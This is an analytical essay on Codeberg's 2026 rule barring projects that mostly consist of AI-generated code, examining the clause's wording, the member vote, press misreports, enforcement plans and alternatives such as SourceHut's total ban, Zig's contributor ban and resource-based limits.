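# Defining and enforcing "mostly AI-generated" under Codeberg's 2026 hosting rule

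## Codeberg, the July 2026 vote and the wording of the rule

Codeberg is a website where programmers store and develop free software, whose license lets anyone use, study, change and share it. A nonprofit association in Berlin, Codeberg e.V., runs the site. In July 2026, the association's members voted to bar projects that consist mostly of code written by generative AI. AI-assisted work is still allowed. The rule is two sentences long and contains no percentage or test, so its effect depends largely on how a few ordinary words are interpreted, especially "mostly".

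### Forges, commits and coding agents

Programmers call a site of this kind a forge, meaning a site that hosts software projects with their code, history, bug reports and automated tests. GitHub, which belongs to Microsoft, is the best known; SourceHut is much smaller. A project keeps its files in one or more repositories, which also hold a record of every change to those files. Each recorded change is called a commit. It carries an author's name, a date and a short message, and may affect one line or ten thousand. The record shows who submitted the lines but not necessarily where they came from.

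Many projects also use the forge for continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), which automatically builds, tests and releases their software, often after every commit. This takes processor time and disk space on the forge, so a project that commits fifty times a day can use far more of both than one that commits once a week.

The generative AI in question is the large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Programmers can use an LLM as autocomplete. As they type, the tool proposes the rest of the line or function, and they accept, edit or ignore it. They see each suggestion before it enters the file.

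Coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex instead take an instruction in plain language, such as a request for an export function with tests. The agent then searches the repository, edits as many files as the job needs, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. If the user allows it, the agent also makes the commit. The user may read all, some or none of the result. Programmers use the term "vibe coding" for building software this way while reading or writing little or none of the code. There are many levels of AI use between autocomplete and an unattended agent. Codeberg acknowledged this range when it announced the vote, noting that some developers now rarely code by hand, while others delegate only specific tasks.

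### The association

The letters "e.V." stand for *eingetragener Verein*, a registered association under German law. Members pay a fee and meet once a year in an assembly, which decides on the budget and on proposals. Every two years they elect a Presidium of up to eight people, which appoints a small Executive Board to run daily business. People can use the site without joining the association, and few users join. In the autumn of 2025 Codeberg counted 1,208 members, more than 200,000 user accounts and more than 300,000 repositories. Of the members, 786 could vote, and most of the others were supporting members, who pay but cannot vote. The association had two part-time employees, three servers and a group of volunteers. In 2026, before the vote, Codeberg put its paying members at 1,691 and stressed that it had no large sponsor who could press it to change direction.

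Codeberg limited what it hosted long before it had a rule about AI. Public repositories must carry a free license, and in 2025 the assembly widened that requirement so that books, slides, artwork and public-domain material would officially qualify alongside software. Codeberg's *Frequently Asked Questions* also limit private repositories, allowing contributors to free software up to 100 MB of private content. Codeberg admits that this rule is imprecise and mostly applies it case by case. Anyone who wants more than 750 MiB of storage for a repository, or heavy CI/CD, should ask first, and users cannot pay for an exception.

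So the members added the AI rule to a set of conditions that the people running Codeberg already applied with discretion. A moderator can check the older conditions by looking up a license or measuring a repository's size, but the AI rule depends on how the code was produced, which the files may not show.

### From proposal to result

The blogger マリウス, in *I Regret Migrating to Codeberg*, dates the proposal to 29 June 2026. It was a pull request (a proposed change that others can inspect and comment on) to Codeberg's Terms of Use. The annual assembly followed. A member who took part wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that each proposal got a short presentation and a few minutes of questions, and that the text was already final by then. The member had wanted to know whether generated code really strained the servers, but phrased the question badly and got an answer about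 bots that scrape the site.

Ballots then went out by email. The poll bore the title "Disallow vibe-coded projects (Terms of Use amendment)", and members could agree, disagree or abstain on the changes in the pull request. Voting lasted 14 days and ended on 22 July. Codeberg published the result on its blog the next day, along with that of a companion vote in which the association pledged not to train LLMs on hosted code. (The same assembly also produced a separate ban on cryptocurrency projects.)

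There were 358 votes in favor, 144 against and 14 abstentions. Bada (2026), in *L'anti-GitHub européen dit non au code écrit par Claude et Codex*, reported that 71% of Codeberg's community had voted for the ban. That percentage is correct if abstentions are excluded, but 69% of all 516 votes were in favor. Describing the voters as Codeberg's "community" is less accurate. Codeberg put turnout at around 50% of active members, which implies that a little over 1,000 people could vote and roughly 35% of them supported the rule. That is a clear win by the standards of most associations, but weak evidence of what the site's users think.

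マリウス complains about this. Ordinary users learned of the change from a banner at the top of the site on the day it was settled, and マリウス would have liked a banner and a discussion thread while the question was still open. Several people on Hacker News countered that the association belongs to its members and that anyone may join. Even a critic such as Armin Ronacher, a well-known open-source developer, grants that Codeberg is entirely within its rights, but he points out that a majority vote does not make a decision a good one for people who already depend on the platform.

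The procedure seems legitimate enough, but the text was final before the assembly met, so questions raised there could not lead to a definition of "mostly". When users brought questions to the pull request after the result, Codeberg closed that discussion and referred them to a chat room.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

The new text is § 2 (1) 7 of the Terms of Use ("the clause"). Borisov reproduces it in full in *Codeberg Git Hosting Platform Bans Projects Mostly Written by Generative AI*. Under its first sentence, users "must not share projects that mostly consist of code written by" generative AI tools, with Claude and OpenAI Codex given in parentheses as examples. The second sentence gives the reasons for the rule.

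The word "share" puts the duty on whoever places the project on Codeberg, regardless of who prompted the tool. A user who uploads a copy of a stranger's generated program is sharing it too. The wording is less clear for private repositories. In ordinary speech, nobody shares a file that no one else can open, but Codeberg allows private repositories largely for preparing public work, so the rule may often apply later, when the project becomes public.

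The rule applies to a "project" as a whole, so a single generated commit, file or outside contribution does not break it if the project is mostly human work. But the clause does not define "project", and a project does not always correspond to a single repository. Suppose a team writes a library by hand and keeps its website, which an agent generated, in a second repository. The library and website may well pass if they count as one project, but the website fails if each repository is judged separately.

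"Mostly consist of" would normally mean more than half. The present tense suggests that the rule applies to what the project contains now, so it would allow a program whose generated first version people have since replaced. Read literally, the phrase compares generated code with the whole project, including documentation and pictures, but Borisov takes it to mean repositories in which most of the code is generated. A game with a lot of hand-drawn art and an entirely generated engine could pass on the literal reading and would fail on Borisov's. Although the wording is ambiguous, Borisov's reading is very likely the intended one, since both of the stated reasons concern code.

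The clause covers only code, so it does not apply to a wholly generated manual, novel or set of slides. This is a real limit because the site now officially welcomes such works. It is unclear whether configuration files, web page markup or test data count as code.

"Written by" refers to where the code came from. Borisov observes that the rule has no exception for generated code that a person has since reviewed, and infers that it depends on which tool produced the code rather than whether the author checked or understood it. The word "written" fits an agent that produces whole files better than it fits autocomplete, where a person begins a line and the tool finishes it, though both may use an LLM.

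The words "including services such as" make the named tools examples only, so the clause also covers GitHub's Copilot and models that run on the programmer's own computer. Because the first example is Claude in general rather than Claude Code, code copied from a chat window counts along with code from an agent.

### The two reasons

The first reason is that such projects have an unclear copyright status, for which the clause cites § 2 (1) 1 and § 2 (1) 3. The former requires anyone who publishes on Codeberg to put the content under a free license so that others can reuse it. A license is permission from the rights holder, so there is nothing to license if nobody holds copyright in generated code. If the tool has reproduced somebody else's code, the uploader is licensing another person's work.

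The first of these worries is weaker than it looks, because Codeberg accepts public-domain works and even recommends a public-domain declaration to authors who do not care about copyright. The second, which Codeberg calls "license laundering", is more serious. It happens when an LLM reproduces copyleft-licensed code from its training data without the license. A copyleft license obliges people who build on the code to keep their versions free, and that obligation is lost when the code is reproduced this way.

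The second reason is that such projects have few safeguards against harmful code, with a reference to § 2 (1) 5. Borisov paraphrases this as a lack of safeguards in the AI *tools*, but the clause refers to the *projects*. The difference matters because a maintainer outside Anthropic cannot change Claude's safeguards but can add a safeguard to the project by reading and testing every line. The second reason is then much weaker for that project, but the prohibition still applies.

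Neither reason explains why the rule applies only to projects that are "mostly" generated. If generated code has an unclear copyright status, a project that is 30% generated has the problem in 30% of its code, and a single harmful function can do damage. The purpose of the rule is therefore little help in working out what "mostly" means. The announcement gives other reasons, including server load, hardware prices and declining trust between contributors, but these are not in the clause and do not imply a particular share of code either.

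The clause also does not define a generative AI tool, specify what would count as proof, or set a start date. It is not limited to code from after July 2026, and it does not exempt projects that were already on the site. The blog post adds informal guidelines on which projects have reason to worry, but members voted on the clause, not on the guidelines. Ronacher's objection suggests that adding the missing percentage, such as 50%, would not help moderators much. He could not assign authorship percentages even to his own projects, and a moderator would not have been present while the code was written.

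### Errors in the press reports

Several reports misstated the rule. Bada's French headline describes Codeberg as refusing code written by Claude and Codex, without the qualifier "mostly", although the article correctly specifies repositories that are mostly generated. It's FOSS's *Codeberg Has Drawn a Hard Line on Use of AI* summarizes the rule correctly but later refers to a ban on "most AI-generated projects", which means most such projects rather than projects that are mostly AI-generated. Posch (2026), in *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects*, writes of "substantially" generated code, arguably a lower bar than "mostly". Posch also presents the companion pledge, which binds only Codeberg itself, as a ban on scraping by others.

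Open Source For You's *Codeberg Bans AI-Generated Repositories To Protect Open-Source Commons* (2026) errs in the opposite direction. It describes a ban on "unreviewed" projects and on generated code "lacking human oversight", but the clause has no such qualification. The mistake is understandable, because the ballot's title was about vibe coding, which suggests that nobody looked at the code. It is also the most harmful of these errors for a developer, who could conclude that careful review makes a fully generated project safe on Codeberg. The article also dates the vote to 23 July, a day late. OMG! Ubuntu (2026) is right on the main point, that the rule is not a blanket ban and "mostly" is the important qualifier.

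Codeberg's blog has not cleared the matter up since. In late October 2026 its newest entry was still the July announcement, *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs* (FLOSS stands for free/libre and open-source software). A clarification might not need another vote. In the discussion of the cryptocurrency ban, which traeai's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency Projects* reproduces, the Codeberg insider who proposed that ban wrote that the Presidium or the Board can make small clarifications to a text after members have approved it. A definition of "mostly" could decide which projects have to leave, so it probably would not count as small.

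## Codeberg's position: a broad rule applied by human judgment

Codeberg is free to use. Donations and membership fees fund it, and one of the three servers it ran in late 2025 was donated. Its case for the AI rule starts from the purpose of this funding, which is to help programmers work together on free software. A project that uses a lot of the site's resources should therefore have a community around it. When Codeberg announced the vote, it argued that many generated projects have no community. A lone developer with an agent works as fast as a large team and uses as many of the forge's resources, but hardly anybody uses the result. Codeberg calls these "ghost projects".

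### What a ghost project costs

Codeberg describes projects with constant code changes, heavy CI/CD testing and frequent, large release files, built for what sometimes looks like more platforms than there are users. It says some projects with one developer and virtually no users consume at least as many resources as some of the largest community projects on the site.

An earlier post about storage makes that easier to believe. Codeberg (2025) wrote that many large projects use very little storage, sometimes a few megabytes, and work to keep it that way, so matching one of them doesn't take much. The comparison is good evidence of unfairness, but it shows little about the total load.

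The announcement's only figure for Codeberg's own costs is the price of a type of drive, which has risen from €700 "some years ago" to €3,700. The drive is also often out of stock. Codeberg owns its hardware and so avoids rising cloud rents, but it pays the new prices whenever it replaces or adds a drive. It blames the increase on the training and use of LLMs. Even if that is right, the higher price applies equally to every gigabyte, whether it holds hand-drawn game art or generated code. Removing generated projects from Codeberg would not lower drive prices or stop AI companies' crawlers, which request every page on the site, including old versions of unchanged files, and trigger resource-intensive database queries.

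The rule can reduce only the load from generated projects, and Codeberg has not said how many of these it hosts or what share of storage and CI/CD time they take. SourceHut's *ToS changes and LLMs* (2026), which announced a stricter rule a month later, contains the same complaint about wasted build time, large codebases and frequent commits, also without numbers. Two forges reporting the same problem is some evidence that it exists, but doesn't show how large it is.

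Storage does not seem to be the main problem, at least for one project at a time. By default, an account may fill 750 MiB with repositories and another 1.5 GiB with releases, packages and attachments. The announcement does not give the size of the €3,700 drive. If it holds 8 TB, like the two that Codeberg bought in 2025, an account that fills its whole allowance uses roughly a little over a euro's worth of disk, before backup copies. Thousands of such accounts would matter, and so would the cost of serving large files to the public. CI/CD is probably the more serious expense, but Codeberg already had some control over it. *Request what you need* requires users to apply for access to Codeberg's hosted Woodpecker CI service and to keep their usage reasonable for the project's purpose. Newcomers may be turned down.

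### Does generated code outrun its use?

Independent evidence supports part of Codeberg's account. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, combining their public activity with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched developers who started using an AI tool with similarly active developers from exactly a year earlier, and compared how the two groups' output changed.

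Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50%, and releases (packaged versions for users) by 30%. The economists say this is because people still have to review, test and integrate the code, and AI has sped up those steps much less.

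This gap matters to a forge because a commit can trigger an automated build even if no release follows. Taken at face value, the figures imply slightly more than twice as many commits per release as before (2.8 divided by 1.3), although the two estimates come from partly different groups of developers.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people used the additional software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026. But total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, stayed flat or fell in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

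Codeberg seems to be right that code is growing faster than its use. But the 79% complicates its argument, because most new iPhone apps had almost no audience even before the surge, and generated code has made this only somewhat more common. The economists also cannot tell whether the new apps are worse or whether users fail to find them. On SourceForge, an older site for desktop software and the closest of their four marketplaces to Codeberg, they found no acceleration in new software.

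The study is also an imperfect match for the projects that worry Codeberg. It counts users of autocomplete, whom Codeberg accepts, along with other adopters of the tools, and it does not measure storage or CI/CD time. It leaves out people with no earlier activity on GitHub, and services such as Replit and Lovable that let non-programmers build software. These newcomers and non-programmers may well be the people who create ghost projects. If so, the study understates the problem.

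But the extra load may come largely from experienced developers. Among people who adopted agents that work alongside them, the least active quarter increased their commits by 217% from an average of 0.4 a week, or roughly one extra commit a week. The most active quarter increased theirs by 62% from an average of about 21, or roughly 13 extra commits a week. If Codeberg's users behave similarly, most of the additional commits come from people who were already prolific.

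### The argument from collaboration

Codeberg would object to generated projects even if storage cost nothing. It sees free software as a social activity in which even a very small tool can grow into something larger, because someone finds it, uses it and sends an improvement. With an LLM, that person can generate a new tool instead of adopting the existing one. More code is shared as a result, but much of it has no maintainer and no prospect of getting one.

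Joining an existing project also becomes less pleasant. Maintainers spend their time reviewing low-effort generated contributions, many of them well meant. Some contributors tell their LLM to hide its traces, which makes reviewers suspicious, and people who did the work themselves are accused of using AI. Codeberg calls the result a vicious cycle: as collaboration becomes harder, more people generate something for their own use, which leaves fewer people to collaborate with.

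The mechanism is plausible, but Codeberg offers observations rather than data, and the GitHub figures do not clearly support it. If people were mainly leaving shared projects to write one-off programs, new repositories should be growing faster than merged pull requests. Demirer and colleagues found that both have sped up since early 2025, but merged pull requests have sped up more. This is weak evidence against Codeberg's explanation, because an agent can open pull requests in its user's own repository without involving anyone else.

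The disagreement is also about values. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to make teams smaller, because AI lets fewer people do more and small teams have fewer communication problems. Smaller teams are a saving for a company but a loss for Codeberg, which exists partly to bring people together.

### The guidelines, item by item

The announcement ends with what Codeberg calls "early, but informal guidelines". They contain ten items in three groups.

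| Codeberg's expectation | Project or user | What mainly decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Probably unaffected | Has an active community that cares about and maintains the software | Community |
| Probably unaffected | Has a significant history from before LLMs | History |
| Probably unaffected | Maintainer accepted generated contributions from others, knowingly or not, but the project otherwise makes no heavy use of LLMs | Authorship |
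| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Side project or experiment that uses few resources | Resource use |
| Discouraged but probably tolerated | Specific tool or custom script that would be unlikely to find a community even if a person had written it | Community |
| Possibly no longer welcome | Agents created the project autonomously | Authorship |
| Possibly no longer welcome | People write and maintain it with heavy use of LLMs | Authorship |
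| Possibly no longer welcome | Uses far more storage or CI/CD than the people involved could have produced by hand | Resource use |
| Possibly no longer welcome | Has close ties to the LLM ecosystem, such as an LLM-written tool for using LLMs | Subject |
| Possibly no longer welcome | User sends generated contributions to projects that forbid them | Conduct |

Only three of the ten items depend mainly on who or what wrote the code, which is the clause's only test. Five depend on community, history or resource use, which the clause doesn't mention.

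If an agent writes every line of a program that then attracts an active community, the clause forbids the project, but the guidelines suggest that Codeberg is unlikely to act against it. A significant pre-LLM history similarly helps a project whose maintainers have since replaced most of the old code with generated code. Codeberg gives no date for "pre-LLM". A reasonable one would be June 2022, when, according to Demirer and colleagues, GitHub launched the first widely adopted LLM coding assistant. A project that starts today can never benefit from this item, however carefully its author works. The item on outside contributions fits the clause much better, and it spares maintainers from investigating the origin of every patch.

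The tolerated projects are the clearest departure from the rule's text. A small script that Claude wrote from start to finish is entirely generated, so it breaks the rule under any reading of "mostly", but Codeberg says it probably won't act. It compares these cases to private repositories, which it also discourages but often tolerates. This is in tension with its statement, a few paragraphs earlier, that it does not want to be a place to dump generated single-use software. The likely reason is that a small script uses almost none of the forge's resources, while finding and removing it would take a volunteer's time.

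The unwelcome group goes beyond the clause in places. Someone who plans, reviews and debugs with an LLM but types the code personally makes heavy use of LLMs without sharing a mostly generated project. The resource item requires a moderator to imagine what the same people could have made by hand, and a lone developer who builds a hand-written program for twelve platforms every night might fail that test. A hand-written program for chatting with an LLM has close ties to the LLM ecosystem, but Codeberg may not mean to include it, since Codeberg's own example is an LLM-written tool. The last item concerns how a user behaves in other people's projects, which the clause does not cover.

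Items can also conflict. A ten-year-old project with a lively community may now use agents for most of its work, which puts it in both the safest group and the least welcome one. Codeberg does not say which consideration takes priority. The arguments about resources and collaboration favor keeping such a project, but the wording of the clause may not.

### Enforcement without a search

Codeberg told users not to expect mass deletions within days. Its moderators will work out how to apply the rule from cases like those in the guidelines, rather than start by compiling a full list of repositories to remove. The association will not put significant time or resources into automatic scanning. Even owners of projects in the least welcome group do not have to move right away.

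The announcement does not explain how a case would reach a moderator. In a forum thread, *Codeberg new LLM policy*, a self-described "not very active" member of the association expected most cases to come from user reports. The member thought the team was too small to enforce the rule fully, but valued it as a signal to prospective users. Another participant guessed that Codeberg mainly wanted grounds for removing projects that were already causing trouble. Neither speaks for Codeberg, but both guesses fit what it has said.

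Relying on reports takes little effort, but it means that a project's chance of a review depends on how visible it is and whether it has annoyed anyone. A little-known project may stay for years with the same share of generated code as one that gets reported. Reports could also worsen the mistrust that Codeberg complains about, since users would have a reason to look for signs of AI in one another's work.

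Codeberg's practice has differed from its terms before. Until it widened its license requirement in 2025, it quietly tolerated blogs, slides and artworks that the terms technically excluded. It changed the wording after finding that the old version scared away people whose work it wanted to host. The day after the vote on the AI rule closed, it announced that its practice would again differ from its terms.

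### A standard or a number

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, which anyone with a speedometer can check, while a duty to drive carefully is a standard, which someone has to apply to the circumstances. Codeberg plans to use the clause as a standard, although "mostly" suggests a proportion and makes it look a little like a rule.

Codeberg has good reasons not to set a numerical limit. A limit is useful only if people can measure the quantity, and nobody has a reliable way to measure how much of a project's code is generated. A limit of 50% would also encourage people to aim for 49%, perhaps by padding the project with hand-written files. It would treat a 200-line script that is 60% generated as worse than a large project that is 40% generated and runs tests all day, although the large project uses far more of Codeberg's resources. The limit might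 also become outdated quickly. Claude Code came out in early 2025, and a year later it had signed or authored more than 5% of all public commits on GitHub, by Demirer and colleagues' count, which they consider an underestimate. Codeberg's members normally vote on changes to the terms only once a year, so the limit could be slow to change.

Codeberg's experience with storage is less encouraging. For years it had no fixed limits and contacted maintainers when a project seemed wasteful. In May 2025 it introduced the current numerical limits and admitted that handling excessive use case by case had been harder than expected. Those limits are not absolute. In *More power for you* (2024), Codeberg promised that every project would still get what it needed if the association could afford it. It planned to grant many exceptions automatically, based on signs such as the age of the account and the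 popularity of its projects. The limit determines who has to ask for more storage, and people decide the difficult requests. Even so, Codeberg described its process for handling exceptions as "hardly scalable".

With the AI rule, Codeberg has gone back to judging case by case, and whether a project is mostly AI-generated is harder to judge than its disk usage. Codeberg may still manage this if it acts only on a few expensive or notorious projects, but it would not if users began reporting hundreds.

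The best-known objection comes from Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*. Ronacher wants a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the open-source software on it, and thinks a democratic host without a clear constitution can be worse at both than a corporation. Codeberg leaves "mostly" undefined, so its moderators and community decide the details of the policy, and Ronacher thinks the community is already much stricter than the written rule. The developers most likely to leave are then those who use AI a good deal but not for everything, because they cannot tell whether their projects are allowed. Ronacher would prefer either a stricter ban or rules aimed directly at spam and resource use.

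Codeberg would probably reply that it never promised neutrality. Maganti (2026) makes this point in *GitHub has alternatives, but no replacement*, arguing that Codeberg has always presented itself as a mission-driven alternative to GitHub and that much of the disappointment came from people who wanted a universal replacement. Codeberg could add that its moderators have long applied vague conditions, such as the one on private repositories, and that the announcement promises users "humans at the other end" who care about free software.

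This addresses the concern about neutrality better than the one about predictability. A host with a mission can still tell people in advance what it will remove, as Codeberg does with its license requirement. Private repositories are also only a limited comparison, because less is at stake. Someone who wants more private storage can file a request before uploading anything, and a refusal is an inconvenience. The announcement describes no similar way to get a ruling on a partly generated project, and an unfavorable decision could force its maintainers to move its code, bug reports and contributors to another site. Until Codeberg decides some cases publicly, a developer choosing where to start a project can rely only on the guidelines, which Codeberg can change without a vote.

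## Two alternatives: ban all generated code, or limit resource use instead

A forge can avoid the word "mostly" by banning generated code altogether, or by ignoring who wrote the code and limiting the resources a project takes from the servers and from other users. SourceHut chose a ban on 27 August 2026, five weeks after Codeberg published the result of its vote. Codeberg's best-known critics prefer limits on resource use.

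### SourceHut's clause

SourceHut's new terms prohibit "original content written with or which facilitates the use of" LLMs and other generative AI, and have applied to new projects since 10 September. Staff made the decision themselves, a week after a discussion in which users broadly supported restrictions. Codeberg's clause covers only code, but SourceHut's ban also covers artwork, bug reports and emails. It applies even when the tool only assisted, so using AI autocomplete would seem to break it.

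The part about software that "facilitates" LLM use concerns what a program does, no matter who wrote it. The developer Jarkko Sakkinen asked Codeberg about such a case before publishing Puu OS, an operating system preconfigured to run LLMs on the user's own machines. He had spent at least five months building it by hand. Codeberg's clause doesn't forbid the project, although the guidelines express wariness about close ties to the LLM ecosystem. SourceHut would reject it, and a moderator could make that decision from the project's description alone.

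The word "original" is there to allow copies. Linux, the operating system kernel, accepts AI-assisted code, so without that word nobody could keep a copy of it on SourceHut. SourceHut explains that a Linux developer may host a personal copy and prepare patches in it. A team responsible for one part of the kernel may also work there if its own AI policy matches SourceHut's. AI-assisted code in the rest of Linux doesn't disqualify either of them. But Linux as a whole could not use SourceHut as its main host, because Linux's AI policy is too permissive.

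Whether files are acceptable can therefore depend on where the project develops them. That works for Linux but is less clear for small projects. Suppose a developer writes a program with Claude on GitHub and keeps a copy on SourceHut. The copy is a mirror, but its content is the developer's own. SourceHut says it had mirrors of "major codebases" in mind, which suggests it would not accept this one.

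SourceHut discourages private use of LLMs but doesn't prohibit it. Developers may ask an LLM questions, or have it review code and look for security holes, and then write the code themselves. The clause applies to content on SourceHut's servers, and here a person wrote all of that content. SourceHut also acknowledges that LLMs find real bugs and have made free software more robust.

This exemption fits poorly with SourceHut's reasons. SourceHut complains about server load, but says its rationale is more about politics and ethics, above all the energy that AI consumes. Reviewing code with an LLM also uses energy. The exemption makes more sense as a practical concession, since a forge cannot know what its users ask a chatbot.

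### Enforcement by honesty

SourceHut will not use automated detection or go looking for hidden AI use. It relies on its users' honesty, as it already does for payment, where users choose a price they can afford and can ask for free service without proving they need it. If SourceHut discovers that someone has lied about using AI, it will suspend the account. A project that openly wants to keep using AI has to leave, but SourceHut sets no fixed deadline and offers help with the move.

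SourceHut exempts past AI use. A project with generated code may stay if it adopts a policy for future work that follows the new terms, and SourceHut promises to act against users who shame or harass people over past AI use. Codeberg's clause has no such exemption. SourceHut's version is fairer to people who chose the site under its old terms, but moderators must also establish when a generated file was added to an older project, because only files added after the change are violations.

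SourceHut has some experience with banning a whole category of projects. In *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*, DeVault (2022) gave the owners of cryptocurrency-related projects two months to leave and let them ask for permission to stay or appeal a removal. DeVault also wrote that SourceHut had banned only two real users in its history, one of whom had harassed maintainers and ignored emails about it. This makes the promise of patience believable, although the count predates both category bans and leaves out spam accounts and mining abuse. Users can't insist on patience, however, because SourceHut's terms in spring 2026 allowed it to disable any account without notice and for any reason.

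Relying on users' honesty works less well for AI than for prices. SourceHut loses only a small fee when a user lies about money, but its AI rule forces out the users who are honest. In *Goodbye SourceHut*, Hårek describes using LLMs for grunt work, proofreading and planning migrations. SourceHut still allows some of this, but Hårek preferred to leave rather than wonder at every upload whether it broke the rule. A less scrupulous user with the same habits could have stayed and said nothing.

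SourceHut answers that nobody should invest in a platform that will suspend them if their use of generated code is discovered. This should deter a project that hopes to grow, because more people will read its code and talk to its developers, but it is less of a threat to a small project that nobody looks at. Hårek is only one user, but the case shows that a total ban can leave people unsure of what they may do. Ronacher predicted that Codeberg's vague rule would drive away people who use AI moderately, but Hårek, who is such a person, left SourceHut, which has the stricter rule.

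### Zig's stricter rule

Some individual projects go further than SourceHut. One is the programming language Zig, whose developers moved their main repository from GitHub to Codeberg in November 2025. Zig's *Code of Conduct* prohibits generated code and prose, including paraphrases of generated text. Contributors may not use an LLM to correct spelling, translate or find bugs. They also may not share the results of brainstorming with a chatbot, even if they write every word themselves.

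Zig's ban closes most of the gaps that SourceHut leaves open, but reviewers cannot see much of what it forbids, such as private brainstorming with an LLM. Cro (2026), in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, argues that this objection misses the point. Helping a newcomer often takes more work than writing the same change directly, so the effort is worthwhile only if the person stays and becomes a trusted colleague. Zig is therefore betting on the contributor rather than the first patch. It already has more contributions than it can review, and Cro considers it irrational to bet on LLM users when there are plenty of other people to choose from.

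According to Cro, several Zig contributors said they had used no LLM, but follow-up discussion made it obvious that they were consulting one and passing on its mistakes. Zig's rule also protects people from careless accusations by banning public ones and having reports go to two employees of the Zig Software Foundation. Codeberg worries about such accusations and could easily copy this part of the rule.

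The betting argument is convincing for a project but doesn't apply well to a forge. Zig can reject any patch for any reason, so a wrong guess means the contributor loses one patch, whereas a forge's wrong guess means a whole project loses its hosting. Zig's reviewers also know the code under discussion well, while a forge's moderator may be looking at the project for the first time.

A ban can also keep useful work out of a project. Willison (2026) gives the example of Bun, a JavaScript runtime written in Zig and owned by Anthropic. Bun's developers made their modified version of Zig compile Bun four times faster, but did not plan to submit the change to Zig because the project bans LLM-authored contributions. However, a core Zig contributor explained that the patch would have been unacceptable anyway for reasons of language design, which weakens the example.

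Zig is not the only project that bans generated contributions. On 11 November 2026, Open Source Says No, a catalogue of AI policies, listed 22 that do. The bans differ a good deal. The search engine Meilisearch restricts only outside contributions, so the wording leaves its own team free to use AI. The maintainers of stb, a set of C libraries, refuse even bug reports that an AI has analyzed. Both projects are on GitHub, so a project can have a strict AI policy even if its host doesn't.

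A forge that supports a project's ban on generated code may still help enforce it. Zig's *Migrating from GitHub to Codeberg* (2025) partly blamed GitHub's promotion of its Copilot tool for violations of Zig's ban, and expressed hope for fewer on Codeberg. Codeberg's guidelines now support Zig more directly, because a user who sends generated code to a project that forbids it may no longer be welcome anywhere on the site.

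### What a limit of zero settles

Under a total ban, moderators don't have to calculate a percentage, so they don't need to count generated lines or decide whether documentation belongs in the total. If a developer admits to having generated one new file, that establishes a violation, whereas the same admission would prove very little under Codeberg's clause.

Under a ban on all generated code, a moderator would still have to prove that someone used AI, and small amounts are harder to prove than large ones. An agent that wrote an entire program will probably have left signs in many places, while a developer who copied a dozen lines from a chatbot may leave none. The ban would apply to many more people than Codeberg's rule does, but an outsider could identify only some of them. It would also be hard on innocent developers, because they cannot prove that they never used an LLM.

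LibreLane, a chip-design project run mostly by volunteers, chose not to ban generated code. Its *Large Language Model Contribution Policy* states a strong preference for human work and describes hours lost on generated code that could not be merged. But it also says a blanket ban would be "burdensome and likely unenforceable", so it defines the scope of LLM contributions and encourages people to be open about them. SourceHut might well agree about enforcement. Its ban can still work if most users comply voluntarily, as they seem to do with its prices, but there are no figures on compliance.

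### Ronacher's choice

Ronacher could not put authorship percentages on recent projects, which is understandable because developers who work closely with an agent keep revising each other's code. The agent drafts a function, the developer changes half of it, and the agent rewrites the result to fix a bug. This can continue for weeks.

Ronacher would accept either a total ban or rules aimed at spam and resource abuse, because either would be clearer than the current rule. A ban would still disappoint Ronacher, who thinks that free software should welcome LLMs and that they can help people who use them well take power back from large corporations.

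The argument about percentages is right for mixed work like Ronacher's, but some projects are not mixed. A developer who has never opened their project's files knows that close to 100% of the code is generated. Codeberg's clause could work reasonably well for such projects even if it is unworkable for mixed ones.

The choice also leaves out Codeberg's aim of encouraging collaboration, which a storage limit would not achieve. To pursue that aim without asking who or what wrote the code, Codeberg would have to require every project to show some sign of collaboration, and that would exclude a great many hand-written projects.

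### Rules that forges already have

Other code hosts have already set rules on conduct. GitHub prohibits spam, cryptocurrency mining and excessive automated bulk activity, regardless of who or what wrote the code. Before its AI ban, SourceHut told users not to deliberately impair the service for others. The word "deliberately" weakens that rule, because someone who leaves an agent running all night with a wasteful test setup usually means no harm.

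Codeberg's version of a resource limit is better. Codeberg reserves the right to deny service if it considers a project's resource use unreasonable, or if that use affects other people, whatever the owner's intentions. It has also dealt with a similar problem without looking at content. People who tried the site used to set up automatic copies of repositories from other hosts, then leave without deleting them. The copies used a lot of traffic and disk space, so Codeberg stopped offering the feature.

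Before the vote, Codeberg therefore already had much of what Ronacher asks for, since it could act against a generated project that overloaded the servers. The new clause matters for generated projects whose resource use is reasonable, and under the guidelines the small ones will probably be left alone. This leaves a fairly narrow group of substantial, heavily generated projects that stay within their limits. For most others, the clause is mainly a statement of what kind of site Codeberg wants to be, and Codeberg describes the change as a "strong signal about our mission".

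A ban on mostly generated projects could still save volunteers some work, since they would not have to argue about how much resource use is reasonable in each case. But this only helps if proving that a project is mostly generated is easier than proving that it is wasteful, and it is usually harder.

### A checkbox and a separate tier

マリウス proposes the most detailed alternative, in which authors would tick a checkbox if their repository contains LLM-generated code. Codeberg would move those repositories to a separate tier of infrastructure with fewer resources and specific quotas, and might charge for what they use. The repositories could also carry a notice that Codeberg takes no responsibility for their quality, or even that it disapproves of LLMs. Anyone caught not declaring generated code would face a permanent ban.

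Codeberg already gives some kinds of content a smaller allowance, so the tier is less of a change than it sounds. Under the 2025 storage limits, public repositories for personal use, such as a personal website, share the small allowance for private repositories. Codeberg could put declared AI projects in the same class. A ghost project would be unlikely to qualify for the automatic exceptions that Codeberg planned for popular projects, so this system favors collaboration regardless of who wrote the code.

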